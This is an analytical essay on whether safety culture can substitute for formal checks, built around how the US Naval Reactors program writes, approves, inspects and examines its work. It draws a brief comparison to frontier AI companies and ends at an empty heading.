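# Naval Reactors and other high-reliability organizations: can a strong safety culture replace formal checks?

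## What safety culture and formal checks are, and how they might relate

Naval Reactors (NR) is the joint Navy and Department of Energy office responsible for every US naval reactor, from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, founded it in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. Its staff have a reputation for being obsessive about safety, and it also runs one of the world's most exhaustive systems of written rules, inspections and examinations. NR is therefore a good case for asking whether an organization whose staff care enough about safety could do without the rules.

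### Rickover and the office he founded

Rickover came to New York from Russian-ruled Poland at age six. He graduated from the Naval Academy in 1922 and spent most of the Second World War running the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels. In 1946 the Navy sent him with a few other officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. He returned to Washington and argued for a nuclear-powered submarine from whatever post he held. In August 1948 the Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch and put him in charge of it.

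By 1949 he also had an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that by law controlled atomic energy, under which he ran the work for both the Commission and the Navy. Krahn, a former engineer on the office's staff, dates its formal start to early 1949 in *Naval Reactors (NR)*. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

The double arrangement continued after him. The commission's share passed to what is now the Department of Energy, and the director still answers to both the department and the Navy. Federal law makes the office responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance, disposal and radiation control, and for choosing and training the people who run the plants. One organization therefore designs the reactors, staffs them and enforces their safety standards.

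The office controls a network much larger than itself. Its headquarters had about 380 people in 2003, roughly half of them engineers. The whole network is called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, and according to the program (2025), its two main laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people and the six shipyards that build and service nuclear ships employ about 70,000. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists 96 reactor plants, with 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers and 3 research and training platforms. The department asked Congress for $2.39 billion for the office for fiscal 2027, up from $2.13 billion the year before, and the Navy's budget pays for further propulsion work. Both armed services committees would authorize somewhat less than the department requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration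 (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

### The terms

The phrase "safety culture" entered general use through the international summary report on Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in April 1986. The operators had gone ahead with a delayed electrical test at far lower power than planned and with safety systems disconnected. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, published the report later that year. In 1991 the group defined safety culture, in paraphrase, as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that give safety issues the attention their significance deserves, ahead of other priorities. It divided safety culture into a framework that managers must provide and the attitude of staff toward that framework.

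That definition includes the framework of rules, so a culture that fits it cannot replace those rules. A narrower definition works better here. Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight people in an organization give to safety when nobody is forcing them to. For example, NASA (2003), in a comparison of the Navy's submarine programs with its own human spaceflight program, reported that managers at Naval Reactors have a duty to look for an opposing view when a technical question comes up and nobody disagrees.

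A formal check is a control that applies regardless of what the people involved believe. Examples include written procedures, required approvals, inspections, audits, examinations and certifications. For example, every officer in the nuclear fleet must qualify as an engineering officer by passing a comprehensive examination run by headquarters. The requirement is the same whether candidates care deeply about reactor safety or just want the bonus, and either kind of candidate can fail.

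Independent inspection is a formal check by people who do not report to the manager whose work they check. Naval Reactors, for example, keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to monitor the work. A shipyard manager who is behind schedule can argue with them, but they report to headquarters.

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in the 1980s, and one of their best-known examples is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets near fuel and weapons. NASA's team used the similar phrase "high reliability programs" for Naval Reactors and for SUBSAFE, the Navy's certification program for keeping submarines watertight and able to surface. By the government's account,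 Naval Reactors has had no reactor accident that harmed people or the environment. Because the definition of an HRO is based on results, an organization could meet it by any method, and for a while by luck.

Large companies commonly organize their controls using the three lines model, in which operating managers are responsible for risk, a separate risk function oversees them, and internal audit checks both. In a bank, loan officers answer for the loans they make, a risk department sets lending limits and monitors whether the officers keep to them, and auditors who report to the board test the work of both.

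Naval Reactors has no equivalent of the bank's risk department. NASA's team found safety so embedded in the ordinary engineering organization that a separate safety office was unnecessary. The same list of findings includes detailed technical requirements, and the program verifies their use through "robust audit and review processes". An organization can check nearly everything it does without a safety department, so the lack of one is not, by itself, strong evidence that conviction can replace checks.

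### Three claims and what follows from them

Economists call two inputs substitutes when having more of one makes adding the other less useful, and complements when it makes adding the other more useful. Safety culture and formal checks could be related in either way, or in a third way that these terms do not quite cover.

The substitute claim is that people who care enough will do unprompted what the checks would have made them do. On this view, a welder who would be ashamed of a bad weld does not need an inspector, who adds only cost and delay. The weak version, that committed staff need somewhat fewer checks than indifferent staff, is easy to believe and nearly impossible to refute. The strong version, that a good enough culture can replace the checks, is the one that matters for how to run a hazardous organization.

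The complement claim is that culture and checks make each other work better, because they find different faults and each provides information useful to the other. Even a welder who takes pride in the work cannot see a void inside the metal, but an X-ray can reveal it. The X-ray is more useful when the person reading it looks carefully, and when the welder reports that the welding procedure is producing voids.

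The precondition claim is that checks work only where the culture is already good. People who do not care will sign for inspections they never made, and a false signature looks just like an honest one, so a manager who responds to a weak culture by adding paperwork gets more false paperwork. Under the complement claim, checks are also worth more among committed people, but an inspection regime should do some good even in a cynical workforce, whereas under the precondition claim it should do almost none.

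| Claim | Hazardous organizations with long good records | Removing checks from a committed workforce | Adding checks to an indifferent workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | At least some run without formal checks | No harm | Large benefit, since checks fill the gap |
| Complement | Have both | More accidents | Some benefit, smaller than among committed staff |
| Precondition | Have both, with culture in place first | More accidents | Little benefit; records that look right and are not |

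The strong substitute claim is the most vulnerable of the three because it needs an example of a successful organization that runs reactors, aircraft or chemical plants on its people's commitment to safety, with no required approvals or inspections. One clear case would strongly support the claim. Failing to find one in the likely places counts against it without settling the matter, since organizations may keep useless checks out of habit or because the law requires them.

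Removing the checks would better test whether culture can replace them, but nobody is going to try that on a reactor crew. Any evidence about removing them therefore has to come from lower-stakes settings, where researchers can vary how closely they watch people, and from real organizations where checks lapsed or became a formality.

Much of the safety culture at Naval Reactors comes through a formal check, the hiring process. Krahn writes that officers who wanted to join headquarters had to be in the top tenth of their class at a well-regarded school. Candidates then had three largely technical interviews with senior staff before the director interviewed them himself and made the decision. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the present director told a Senate subcommittee that he still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates. The interview is a formal check because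 nobody can skip it, and the program also uses it to pick people of a certain temperament. The staff's commitment therefore doesn't show that formal checks are unnecessary, because a formal check helped select them.

### Builders who fear what they build

Williams (2026) recalls in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Rickover, on retiring, called nuclear-powered ships "a necessary evil" and suggested he would sink them all. Asked about his obsession with safety, Rickover answered that he had a son, and that he wanted everything he did to be "so safe that I would be happy to have my son operating it". Williams heads the agency that Naval Reactors belongs to and wrote this as a tribute, so his view of what this attitude achieved is a friendly one, but the attitude itself is hard to doubt. Rickover also built a system that took very little on trust. This suggests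 that a strong commitment to safety does not replace formal checks, but it doesn't prove it, since he may have fully trusted his own commitment but not other people's.

Many people at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also fear what they are building. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many of their employees say much the same. If sincere fear can replace formal checks, such a company should focus on hiring people who have it, and outsiders should find it reassuring. If it cannot, a company full of worried people may be no safer than its procedures make it, and regulators and customers can infer little about its safety from that worry.

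Fear surely contributes to safety. A frightened engineer looks for faults that no procedure lists, raises them even when it is inconvenient, and keeps doing so when no inspector is present. But this mostly helps prevent one kind of failure, in which somebody knowingly cuts a corner. A person who cares can still misread a gauge, forget a step at the end of a double shift, or be afraid of the wrong thing.

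Fear can also push people toward risk. Someone who believes a less careful rival will otherwise get there first has a sincere safety reason to hurry. Williams reports that Rickover defended his life's work in a related way, saying he took no pride in it and did it because it was "necessary for the safety of our country". An argument like that can justify a great deal without feeling like a compromise to the person making it. Outsiders also cannot inspect a belief, whereas they can inspect a signed test record and send somebody to repeat the test.

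### What each kind of evidence can show

Program documents are good evidence of which checks exist on paper and what leaders want their staff to value, but not of what staff actually do, for example on a night shift. The people who write them also have an interest in making the program look good. The 2003 comparison is better than most because outsiders led it, but NASA based its account of Naval Reactors on a handful of meetings between October 2002 and June 2003, one of them a training session, and a Naval Reactors official signed off on the accuracy of the descriptions.

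Accident records are harder to distort, and a long one can show that a program as a whole is safe. But it can't show how much culture and checks each contributed if both were there from the start. It also can't separate their effects from those of the engineering. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as inherently stable and able to respond to sudden changes in operation without immediate action by the crew. A rule change with a known date is more informative. The submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef, and the Navy created SUBSAFE in response. Losses before and after that change can be compared, although submarines changed in other ways over the same years.

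Researchers who spend months on a ship or in a control room can see how people use the rules, including when they ignore them. But Berkeley's researchers and those who followed them mostly studied organizations with good records, and a habit that all of these organizations share might be just as common among organizations that later had a disaster.

Surveys can measure culture and checks separately across many workplaces. Experiments can change one while holding the other fixed, which is the closest anyone gets to the removal test in the table. Most of these studies count minor injuries or small acts of dishonesty, which are very different from a reactor accident. Survey answers may also reflect the culture people think they ought to have.

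Reports on falsified records and exam cheating in the nuclear Navy are the most direct evidence on the precondition claim because they show organizations committed to safety in which a check had become a formality. They cover only detected cases, so they can't show how often this happens.

NASA and the civilian nuclear industry have both tried to copy parts of the Navy's system. Those attempts are the closest thing to a test of whether the Navy's checks work without staff who learned their jobs under them. But there have been few attempts, and the serious ones tended to follow an accident, when money, leadership and public attention were also changing, so the effect of the checks is hard to isolate. Frontier AI companies have an even shorter record, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

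## How Naval Reactors writes, approves and inspects its work

The formal system at Naval Reactors starts with written requirements, and most of the checking is to see whether people have met them. NASA's team described the system in detail in 2003, when the two main laboratories employed only about 5,500 people. Some details may have changed since.

### Written requirements

A set of technical specifications covers every aspect of a reactor's design, construction, operation and maintenance. Other documents cover particular materials and components, required safety analyses, and test procedures. Naval Reactors builds its safety criteria into the technical requirements instead of collecting them in a single document. For example, a designer who follows the specification for a cooling system will include backup pumps without consulting a safety manual.

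Engineers revise the specifications as ships operate, so a fault that one crew discovers can become a requirement in the next design. By 2003 they could draw on more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience, a reactor-year being one reactor in service for one year. The office also encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reason for a technical decision, so that someone who wants to drop a requirement twenty years later can find out what it was for.

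NASA's team contrasted this with its own agency's practice. The Navy set only the requirements that safe operation needed, made sure people could meet them, and allowed very few exceptions. NASA wrote many of its requirements as goals, knowing that some projects would miss them, and a program manager signed a waiver for each miss. Naval Reactors usually refuses requests for waivers. If a waiver seems justified, the office is more likely to decide that the requirement was too narrow and rewrite it.

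This probably affects how people see the rules. An engineer who handles waivers every week learns that requirements are negotiable, but where exceptions are rare, a breach stands out and the person responsible can't call it normal.

### One change, from the laboratory to the ship

Headquarters has four levels: the director, about 25 section heads who report to him, group heads under them, and "cognizant engineers", each of whom is responsible for particular equipment or subjects. The sections' responsibilities overlap on purpose. A problem with a valve in a cooling system concerns the section for valves, the section for fluid systems and the project officer for the affected ship, and perhaps the materials and reactor safety sections too.

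If an engineer at one of the laboratories wants to change how crews maintain that valve, the engineer writes a recommendation, and experts in every related field at the laboratory review it. The laboratory is not allowed to ask headquarters beforehand whether it would agree. Staff who knew what headquarters wanted would tend to recommend it, and headquarters would lose an independent opinion.

Anyone at the laboratory who disagrees with a recommendation can have the disagreement recorded. The recommendation must then include the dissenting view and the reasons for not adopting it. If the dissent concerns reactor safety, the staff must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. The author sends copies of the recommendation to everyone with an interest in the matter, including people at the other main contractor and at headquarters.

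A cognizant engineer at headquarters then circulates the recommendation for comment, consults more experienced colleagues, and often goes back to the laboratory several times with questions. The engineer decides whether to approve the change, approve it with comments, or reject it, and writes a letter of reply.

Before Naval Reactors sends a letter or otherwise acts, every affected technical group must agree in writing, which the office calls concurrence. The author "tissues" the letter, or sends it around headquarters for review, and it must be the author's best effort, not a rough draft for others to fix. The author lists the people who must concur and those who will only receive a copy. Anyone on the copy list who thinks another group should be involved can ask the author to add it, and project officers have a particular duty to watch for such gaps. Letters that need nobody else's concurrence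 are rare.

An engineer who concurs has to be satisfied that the change is sound in his or her own field and suitable overall. The second requirement makes it harder to stay quiet about a problem in someone else's field. A materials expert who finds nothing wrong with the metal but thinks the new instructions will confuse crews should not sign.

The director, whom the staff call the Admiral, gets a pink copy of every letter when its author first circulates it. If he questions a letter, it stays at headquarters until someone, usually the author and the section head, has cleared it with him. He can also bring in people from other fields. No director could study every pink copy closely, but the authors don't know which ones he will study, so they have a reason to write each letter as if he will.

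Engineers who disagree about a letter try to settle it themselves and then go to their section heads. If the sections still can't agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the Admiral hears about both the proposal and the dissent. He then either decides or orders more evaluation.

These discussions often change the proposal. If the change is substantial, the author must go back to the people who have already concurred, or circulate the letter again with a new pink copy. Otherwise, their signatures could end up on a version they never read.

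When a change affects what crews do, the section that includes fleet operators on shore duty must concur. Headquarters sometimes also sends a new procedure to a ship to try under controlled conditions before issuing it to everyone. The laboratory or shipyard that receives the final letter should still object if it sees a technical problem.

All of this happens on paper. Nobody may take action by email, and official telephone conversations need a written record. The office has a separate, faster process for urgent problems, such as broken equipment on a ship, but it also requires a written record and all the required reviews. Rickover insisted on writing because he thought it exposed weak arguments that people overlook in conversation.

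Concurrence depends on the judgment of the people who sign. Ten engineers may each assume that the other nine have read the letter carefully. The office tries to prevent this by holding the author and the author's section head responsible for the action no matter how many others sign. All ten may also share the same mistaken belief. The extra signatures then add little, and the only protection is a manager who looks for objections, as managers at Naval Reactors are supposed to do. The procedure also makes it easier to object, because a junior engineer who refuses to concur has a set route to the director and doesn't need the nerve to ask for a meeting.

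At Naval Reactors, an unresolved objection has to reach the director before the office acts. In the Space Shuttle program, the heads of engineering and safety sat on a board that advised the program manager, and if he rejected their advice, it was up to them to appeal to someone above him. But nobody else at Naval Reactors can overrule the director. His eight-year term, which NASA called the longest chartered tenure in the military, reduces any temptation to approve something that will cause trouble only after he has left, but it doesn't protect against his being wrong.

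### Proof that the work meets the requirement

Because an approved procedure doesn't show that a shipyard followed it, the Navy relies on recorded facts, such as test data and signed inspection records, to show that work meets its requirement. It calls these facts objective quality evidence and doesn't accept even a reliable foreman's word as a substitute.

Before key events, such as starting a new reactor for the first time, Naval Reactors selects critical components and traces each one through its records. Auditors ask who installed the component and who inspected it, and they look for those people's training and certification records. They also ask for the test data, the tester's qualifications, the name of the witness, and the origin of the metal. The records for one part can go back to a fracture test on the batch of metal it came from.

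During an overhaul, the written instructions for each job include points at which an inspector or a radiation-control technician must perform a specified check. After the job, engineers review the records, may inspect the work itself, and document every deviation in the system. Before anyone operates the reactor, reviewers review the evidence again and either close each discrepancy or formally accept it as open. Inspectors then check the spaces for later damage. Finally, senior shipyard managers, the head of the local Naval Reactors office and the ship's commanding officer walk through the plant.

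The physical inspections matter because a signed record can be false. They would probably catch a missing bracket or a badly aligned pipe, but probably not a test that somebody signed for and never ran.

A new plant goes through seven phases of testing, which start with a visual check of the installation and end with the ship under way. A Joint Test Group approves the test documents locally and accepts the results. Its members come from the shipyard's nuclear test organization, the local Naval Reactors office, the ship's crew and the laboratory that designed the plant, and all of them must be qualified on that plant. Its decisions must be unanimous, so the shipyard's chief test engineer, who chairs the group and is likely to be under the most schedule pressure, can't overrule the officer who represents the crew. Members who monitor the plant can also stop any operation that looks unsafe.

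Before the reactor first goes critical, meaning it sustains a chain reaction, a team from headquarters examines the crew and the director personally gives permission. He also directly supervises the first sea trial.

### Resident inspectors and visiting auditors

| Check | Who does it | How often | Whom the checkers answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of daily work | Resident field office | Continuous; at shipyards and training reactors, usually unannounced and on any shift | The director |
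| Evaluation of shipyards and training sites | About 20 senior headquarters staff | Every two years, with radiation controls at least yearly | The director |
| Approval of reactor tests | Joint Test Group | Throughout each test program | Four separate organizations |
| Reactor safeguards examination | Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board | Yearly for ships | The command above the ship, with a parallel report to headquarters |
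| Requalification of operators | The ship | Every two years | The commanding officer |
| Review of new reactor designs | Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee | Each new class | Nobody in the program |

In 2003 about 240 people worked in the field offices, with about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. When field staff at a laboratory record a deficiency, the manager responsible has a week to reply with a plan to correct it. After a formal audit, the field office must also approve the contractor's plan, and it checks that the contractor carries it out. At shipyards and training reactors, field staff watch the work itself and can stop an unsafe operation. If a field representative orders a training reactor shut down, it can't restart until the director agrees.

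Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reported that Naval Reactors field staff at the Knolls laboratory visited two training reactors each week and observed each for three hours (GAO, 1991). Once a quarter they also monitored the reactors for 36 continuous hours. Some of the weekly visits were unannounced. When the field staff wanted to review documents, they gave reactor staff half a day's notice to collect them.

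Resident inspectors can become too friendly with the people they inspect, because they work beside them for years and hear about the schedule every day. Naval Reactors reduces this risk by sending senior people from headquarters to run the field offices. Many of them later return to headquarters in its highest posts, so their careers depend on headquarters' opinion of them, not the shipyard's.

The office monitors its 30 to 35 critical suppliers through inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees military contractors. Naval Reactors hand-picks these inspectors and gives them their technical instructions directly, and one of its field offices audits their work.

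Visiting teams from headquarters include the people responsible for the requirements, typically a senior executive and the engineer in charge of the subject. Besides checking that forms are filled in, as any auditor could, the engineer who wrote a rule can see whether the work serves the rule's purpose, and may learn that the rule is impractical. But the engineer may be slow to accept that his own requirement is the problem, and may blame the shipyard instead.

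Every two years, a team of about 20 senior people evaluates each shipyard that does nuclear work and each training site. The evaluation covers work practices, training, quality assurance, environmental protection, emergency preparedness and physical security. The director himself presents the findings. Before the evaluation, the site must write an honest assessment of its weaknesses, and the resident field office writes a separate one. If the team finds a problem that the site's assessment missed, it criticizes the site for missing it and looks at whether the site's managers can judge their own work.

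This gives even a manager who cares only about a good report a reason to be candid, because hiding a weakness risks two findings instead of one. But the incentive works only if inspectors are likely to find the weakness, which takes technical skill and enough time on site. So the candor that Naval Reactors values depends partly on inspection, and a site that went ten years without a competent inspector might gradually lose it.

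The laboratories also have standing safety committees that report to the general manager and are independent of the engineers whose proposals they review. They can comment on a proposal but can't approve or block it, and the general manager settles any disagreement.

### Examining the crews

Most ships give every nuclear operator a written examination at least once a month. Each operator must also requalify every two years by passing another written examination and sometimes an oral board. The commanding officer, executive officer and engineering officer don't have to requalify this way, but they oversee the training and teach many of the sessions.

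Because a ship's officers might grade their own sailors leniently, an outside board also examines the ship. Each year, the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board sends four to seven people for two or three days, including one or two senior officers who have commanded a ship. They oversee written examinations for the whole engineering department, review all its records, interview selected crew members, and watch the crew respond to simulated casualties, the Navy's word for serious equipment failures and accidents. When GAO reviewed the training reactors ashore, the board was examining them every two years.

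The board is part of the Navy but not of the ship's crew, and it examines to standards that the director sets. Its examinations are better evidence of what people know than of how a crew behaves in an ordinary week, because the crew knows it is being watched during the two or three days of drills. The records cover the rest of the year, if people kept them honestly.

Commanding officers also write directly to the director every quarter, or every month while their ship is in maintenance. The quarterly letter covers the crew's training in detail. The heads of field offices and main contractors each speak privately with the director at least every two weeks and write to him as well. He may therefore hear about the same overhaul from both the resident office and the captain, so if one leaves out a problem, the other may report it.

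### Reporting small problems

Ships and sites must report departures from normal operation, including unexpected behavior by equipment or people. They describe what happened and propose an action to prevent a repeat. Engineers at headquarters review the proposal, the director gets a copy, and other parts of the program receive the report so that they can take precautions too.

Naval Reactors sorts problems into three orders and draws them as a triangle with a reactor accident at its peak. A first-order problem is an "incident", and the ship's commanding officer or the head of the facility must report it in writing directly to the director. A second-order problem is a near miss, which managers typically review formally. Third-order problems are deficiencies, the smallest and most common kind. Headquarters gets involved in every incident and some near misses, and the director can also take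 up a deficiency.

The triangle is a variant of one by H. W. Heinrich, a writer on industrial accidents, who put minor events at the base and major ones at the top. Naval Reactors learned from it that dealing with small problems prevents large ones. When future commanding officers are trained, one instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity and another talks about picocuries, a unit 10^18 times smaller, to show how small problems get out of hand. The program treats any radioactive contamination of a person's skin as a significant event.

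This reasoning works best when small and large failures have the same causes. An unrepaired valve or a step that sailors routinely skip can contribute to an accident. But a design error may cause no small problems before it causes a large one. Naval Reactors guards against such errors by requiring several different safety analyses from different groups.

Alarms show why small deviations matter. In 1979 a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island, a civilian nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. More than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more came on when it began. Naval Reactors allows only alarms that need a response from the operators, and operators must tell the commanding officer about any unexpected alarm they can't clear. A crew used to a quiet control panel is much more likely to notice a new alarm.

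When something goes wrong, the site quickly brings together the people involved for a "critique" to establish what happened and how, without assigning blame, and to agree on immediate corrections. For the most significant events, the site then holds a separate meeting with senior managers to look for root causes, decide on lasting corrections, and plan how to check that those corrections have worked. People who expect punishment tend to leave things out, which is a good reason to collect the facts first.

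Sites also hold critiques of events too small to report to headquarters. The examining board and headquarters auditors later read these critiques to judge how well the site finds its own faults.

Event reporting depends on honesty more than the other checks do, because inspectors see only a small part of the work and people often have to admit their own mistakes. Naval Reactors officers are personally accountable for safety and know that a serious report will go straight to the director, so they have some reason to classify an incident as a near miss, even when the critique is friendly. Mandatory reporting does little by itself to prevent this. Inspections help because they may uncover events that officers have played down.

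### What Congress's auditors found

In August 1989, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO for a review in response to allegations of radiation overexposure, unsafe reactor design, and poor handling of asbestos and waste, mostly about Knolls. GAO worked on it from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to classified information. Its staff also wrote to more than 4,000 people who worked for Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone with information to contact them outside working hours.

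From January 1988 to December 1990, Naval Reactors' field offices at the two laboratories carried out 919 formal audits of environmental, health and safety work, more than one every working day. Headquarters did another 28 over almost the same period. The list for one month of 1989 contained 199 radiological deficiencies at the Bettis laboratory's reactor site in Idaho. Virtually all were minor, and the site had marked every one as corrected. GAO took the number as a sign of thoroughness.

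GAO also read more than 1,700 of the more than 12,000 incident reports on the nine training reactors, going back to the 1950s. Rather than sampling at random, it took all the reports since 1988, all those since 1983 that Naval Reactors had rated slightly more significant than the rest, and those on specific safety systems. This selection should have made a serious accident easier to find. GAO found no incident that had damaged reactor fuel, though it could not review incidents that nobody had reported. Typical reports concerned blown fuses and loose wires. In one case a student removed the wrong fuses and the reactor shut down automatically, as it should. In another, a worker went into the reactor space without a pocket radiation meter, which counted as an incident even though his main radiation badge recorded no exposure.

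Thousands of trivial findings can mean that inspectors are thorough, or that they spend their time on faults that are easy to find. A better test is whether outsiders find problems in places that insiders have already checked, and GAO did some of this checking. It took 57 air samples where asbestos seemed likely, and none contained a significant amount. It traced 17 shipments of radioactive waste and 61 of chemical waste and found no gap in the records. It also checked the exposure records of 153 workers and found nothing to correct. But it did find torn asbestos wrapping on pipes, and a radioactive spot smaller than a dime in a Bettis building that staff had already decontaminated. The spot was within federal limits but above the laboratory's own. Insiders had missed these problems, but they were small, which supports GAO's favorable view.

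GAO had already given Congress its main findings in April 1991 testimony, *Nuclear Health and Safety*, where it reported full compliance with federal and state standards on radioactive releases.

It also described one serious failure at a Knolls reactor site in New York, where Navy personnel removed asbestos for three months in 1986 under the laboratory's direction and asbestos in the air rose above the federal limit. Five Naval Reactors representatives investigated and blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned, performed and controlled asbestos work. The laboratory then wrote new asbestos procedures and training that followed its radiation controls as closely as possible.

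The program's radiation record over the same years as this failure was excellent. GAO found no evidence that anyone in the program had exceeded the federal limit on annual radiation exposure since 1967, or the program's own stricter limit since 1984. The laboratory's concern for safety evidently did not protect people from asbestos, which it controlled less formally. This counts against the claim that a strong safety culture can replace formal checks, but it is only one case. Staff at a nuclear laboratory may also have worried less about asbestos than about radiation, so weaker concern may have contributed to the failure along with weaker controls.

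### Outside review and secrecy

Outsiders see little of this system. Naval Reactors enforces its own safety standards. It is exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, and by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. Its field offices are independent of the shipyards and laboratories they inspect, but they report to the director who sets the requirements and is responsible for getting the ships built.

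The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, review the design of each new class of reactor. When the commission was concerned about how much radiation one training reactor might release in an accident, Naval Reactors ordered modifications. A reactor in Idaho did not directly meet the commission's siting criteria, but the commission accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were sufficient. However, Naval Reactors doesn't need the commission's license, and the commission doesn't review how crews operate the reactors from day to day.

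Environmental agencies have more access. From January 1988 to June 1990, federal inspectors visited Knolls and its New York reactor site seven times and reported two deficiencies. State inspectors visited 24 times and found nothing reportable. In July 1990 Pennsylvania cited the Bettis laboratory for groundwater pollution from old waste disposal, not current practice.

GAO has reviewed the program only occasionally, in response to complaints, so this scrutiny depends on someone being willing to complain outside the program. Before its 1991 review, GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including that valves leaked radioactive water and steam.

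Most of the technical requirements are classified, so outsiders can't judge whether they are the right ones. GAO's staff read thousands of classified documents and questioned the classification of 11. Naval Reactors agreed that six did not need to be classified and lowered the classification level of two more. One of the classified reports concerned an employee who got a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO found no sign that Naval Reactors was using secrecy to hide problems, but believed the secrecy had added to public mistrust, especially of Knolls.

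## Personal responsibility and the absence of a safety department

Naval Reactors works nearly as hard at making its people care about safety as it does at checking their work. NASA's team quoted Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, as saying that the only way to run nuclear plants safely for generations was to "establish a system that ingrains in each person a total commitment to safety". That system begins with how people are selected and continues for as long as they stay.

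### Choosing and training people

The director's interview of every officer candidate is the best-known part of the system, and many senior officers disliked it. Eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, Rickover told a House subcommittee that they kept asking him to abolish it (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). They wanted him to set academic standards, admit everyone who met them, and let the training course weed out the failures.

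Rickover refused for two reasons. Some candidates had good grades but could not pass the course, and the interviews kept him from wasting money on them. Others could pass every examination and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. He did not trust a written test to identify them, so he relied on his own judgment. He gave no figures on how often he was right, and they would have been hard to collect because the candidates he rejected never operated a naval reactor.

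The program also screened for character. A serious offense ruled a candidate out, and frequent traffic violations could do so if they suggested recklessness. Anyone who used illegal drugs after entering the service lost nuclear duty for good, however well he performed afterward.

Engineers who join headquarters commit to five years. They take a basic course on reactors and then spend six months at the Bettis laboratory's Reactor Engineering School, so that everyone has the same grounding. After five years the office assesses them and offers the best of them a choice between staying as naval officers and becoming civil servants. Every manager has technical training, including the director of public communications.

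Operators in 1979 trained for a year before joining their first ship. They spent six months at the Nuclear Power School in Florida, where they had about 700 hours of classes, a two-hour examination roughly every ten days and a four-hour one at the end. They then spent 26 weeks at a working reactor on land. Rickover would not train beginners on simulators, because an instructor can undo a mistake on a simulator by resetting a switch, and he thought trainees would learn to expect no consequences from their actions. Students can learn the correct switches on a simulator too, but they are more likely to worry about turning the wrong one when the reactor is real.

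The program tells engineers who prepare, review or approve a recommendation to regard it as their responsibility for the rest of their careers, so a repair that will last only a few years is not good enough. This was a realistic instruction in 1979, when about a quarter of the headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than twenty years. An engineer who expects to still be in the office if a pipe cracks has a selfish reason, as well as a conscientious one, to get it right. The director has a similar reason because the job carries an eight-year term, which President Reagan set by executive order when Rickover retired. Ships' crews cannot stay that long, but they live with one plant for two or three years at a time, and the Navy assigns the crew of a new ship years before its reactor first runs.

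Naval Reactors has had no reactor accident of its own, so it teaches from other organizations' disasters. The most developed example is a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Instructors from the Knolls laboratory explain how a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and go through the decisions that led to the launch. The group then discusses the lessons, above all that managers must seek out minority opinions. Between 1996 and May 2003, Knolls gave the seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people, in groups averaging about 35, small enough for people to argue. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session, three and a half months after the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Attendance figures don't show whether the seminar changed anyone's behavior.

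### Rickover's nine principles

In September 1979, Rickover set out his approach in an article for the first issue of *Management*, a magazine the federal personnel office published for government managers. He wrote it reluctantly, since he thought nobody could learn management by reading about it. His nine principles are ownership, responsibility, attention to detail, priorities, knowing what is going on, hard work, checking up, formality, and facing the facts. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints the article with an introduction.

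Most of these describe how a manager should feel and behave. For instance, someone who owns a job should work as if his or her own children would benefit from it. But "Formality" means putting communications and decisions on record, and "Checking Up" means having an independent source check the work. Rickover's first reason for checking was that "Even the most dedicated individual makes mistakes," and he added that many people are less than fully dedicated.

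A more dedicated workforce would need fewer checks against a lack of dedication, but more dedication does little to prevent the mistakes that dedicated people make. Rickover also considered it essential for someone else to check his own work, so his reliance on checks did not come only from doubts about other people's commitment. This is strong evidence of what he believed, coming from someone who had chosen his own staff and worked with some of them for decades, but it doesn't show that he was right.

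Yang draws a different lesson, that "There is no substitute for people", and points out that Rickover spent most of his testimony on selection and training. He did, but much of what he described was formal checks on people. Yang may be right that people have no substitute, but it doesn't follow that good people can replace checks. At the Nuclear Power School, two instructors wrote each examination, another took it as a trial, and four more people had to approve it. New instructors had to pass oral boards and give a certification lecture. After that they took a written examination every year, and senior staff audited their classes. Students with below-average grades had to sign in whenever they studied at the school. Rickover personally approved the dismissal of any officer student.

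Rickover despised some kinds of checking. In the article, he complained that the government had "more managers and checkers than we have doers", and he blamed a school of management that taught people they could run a program without understanding its technology. His view helps explain why the engineers who write his program's requirements also take part in its audits.

### What he told Congress

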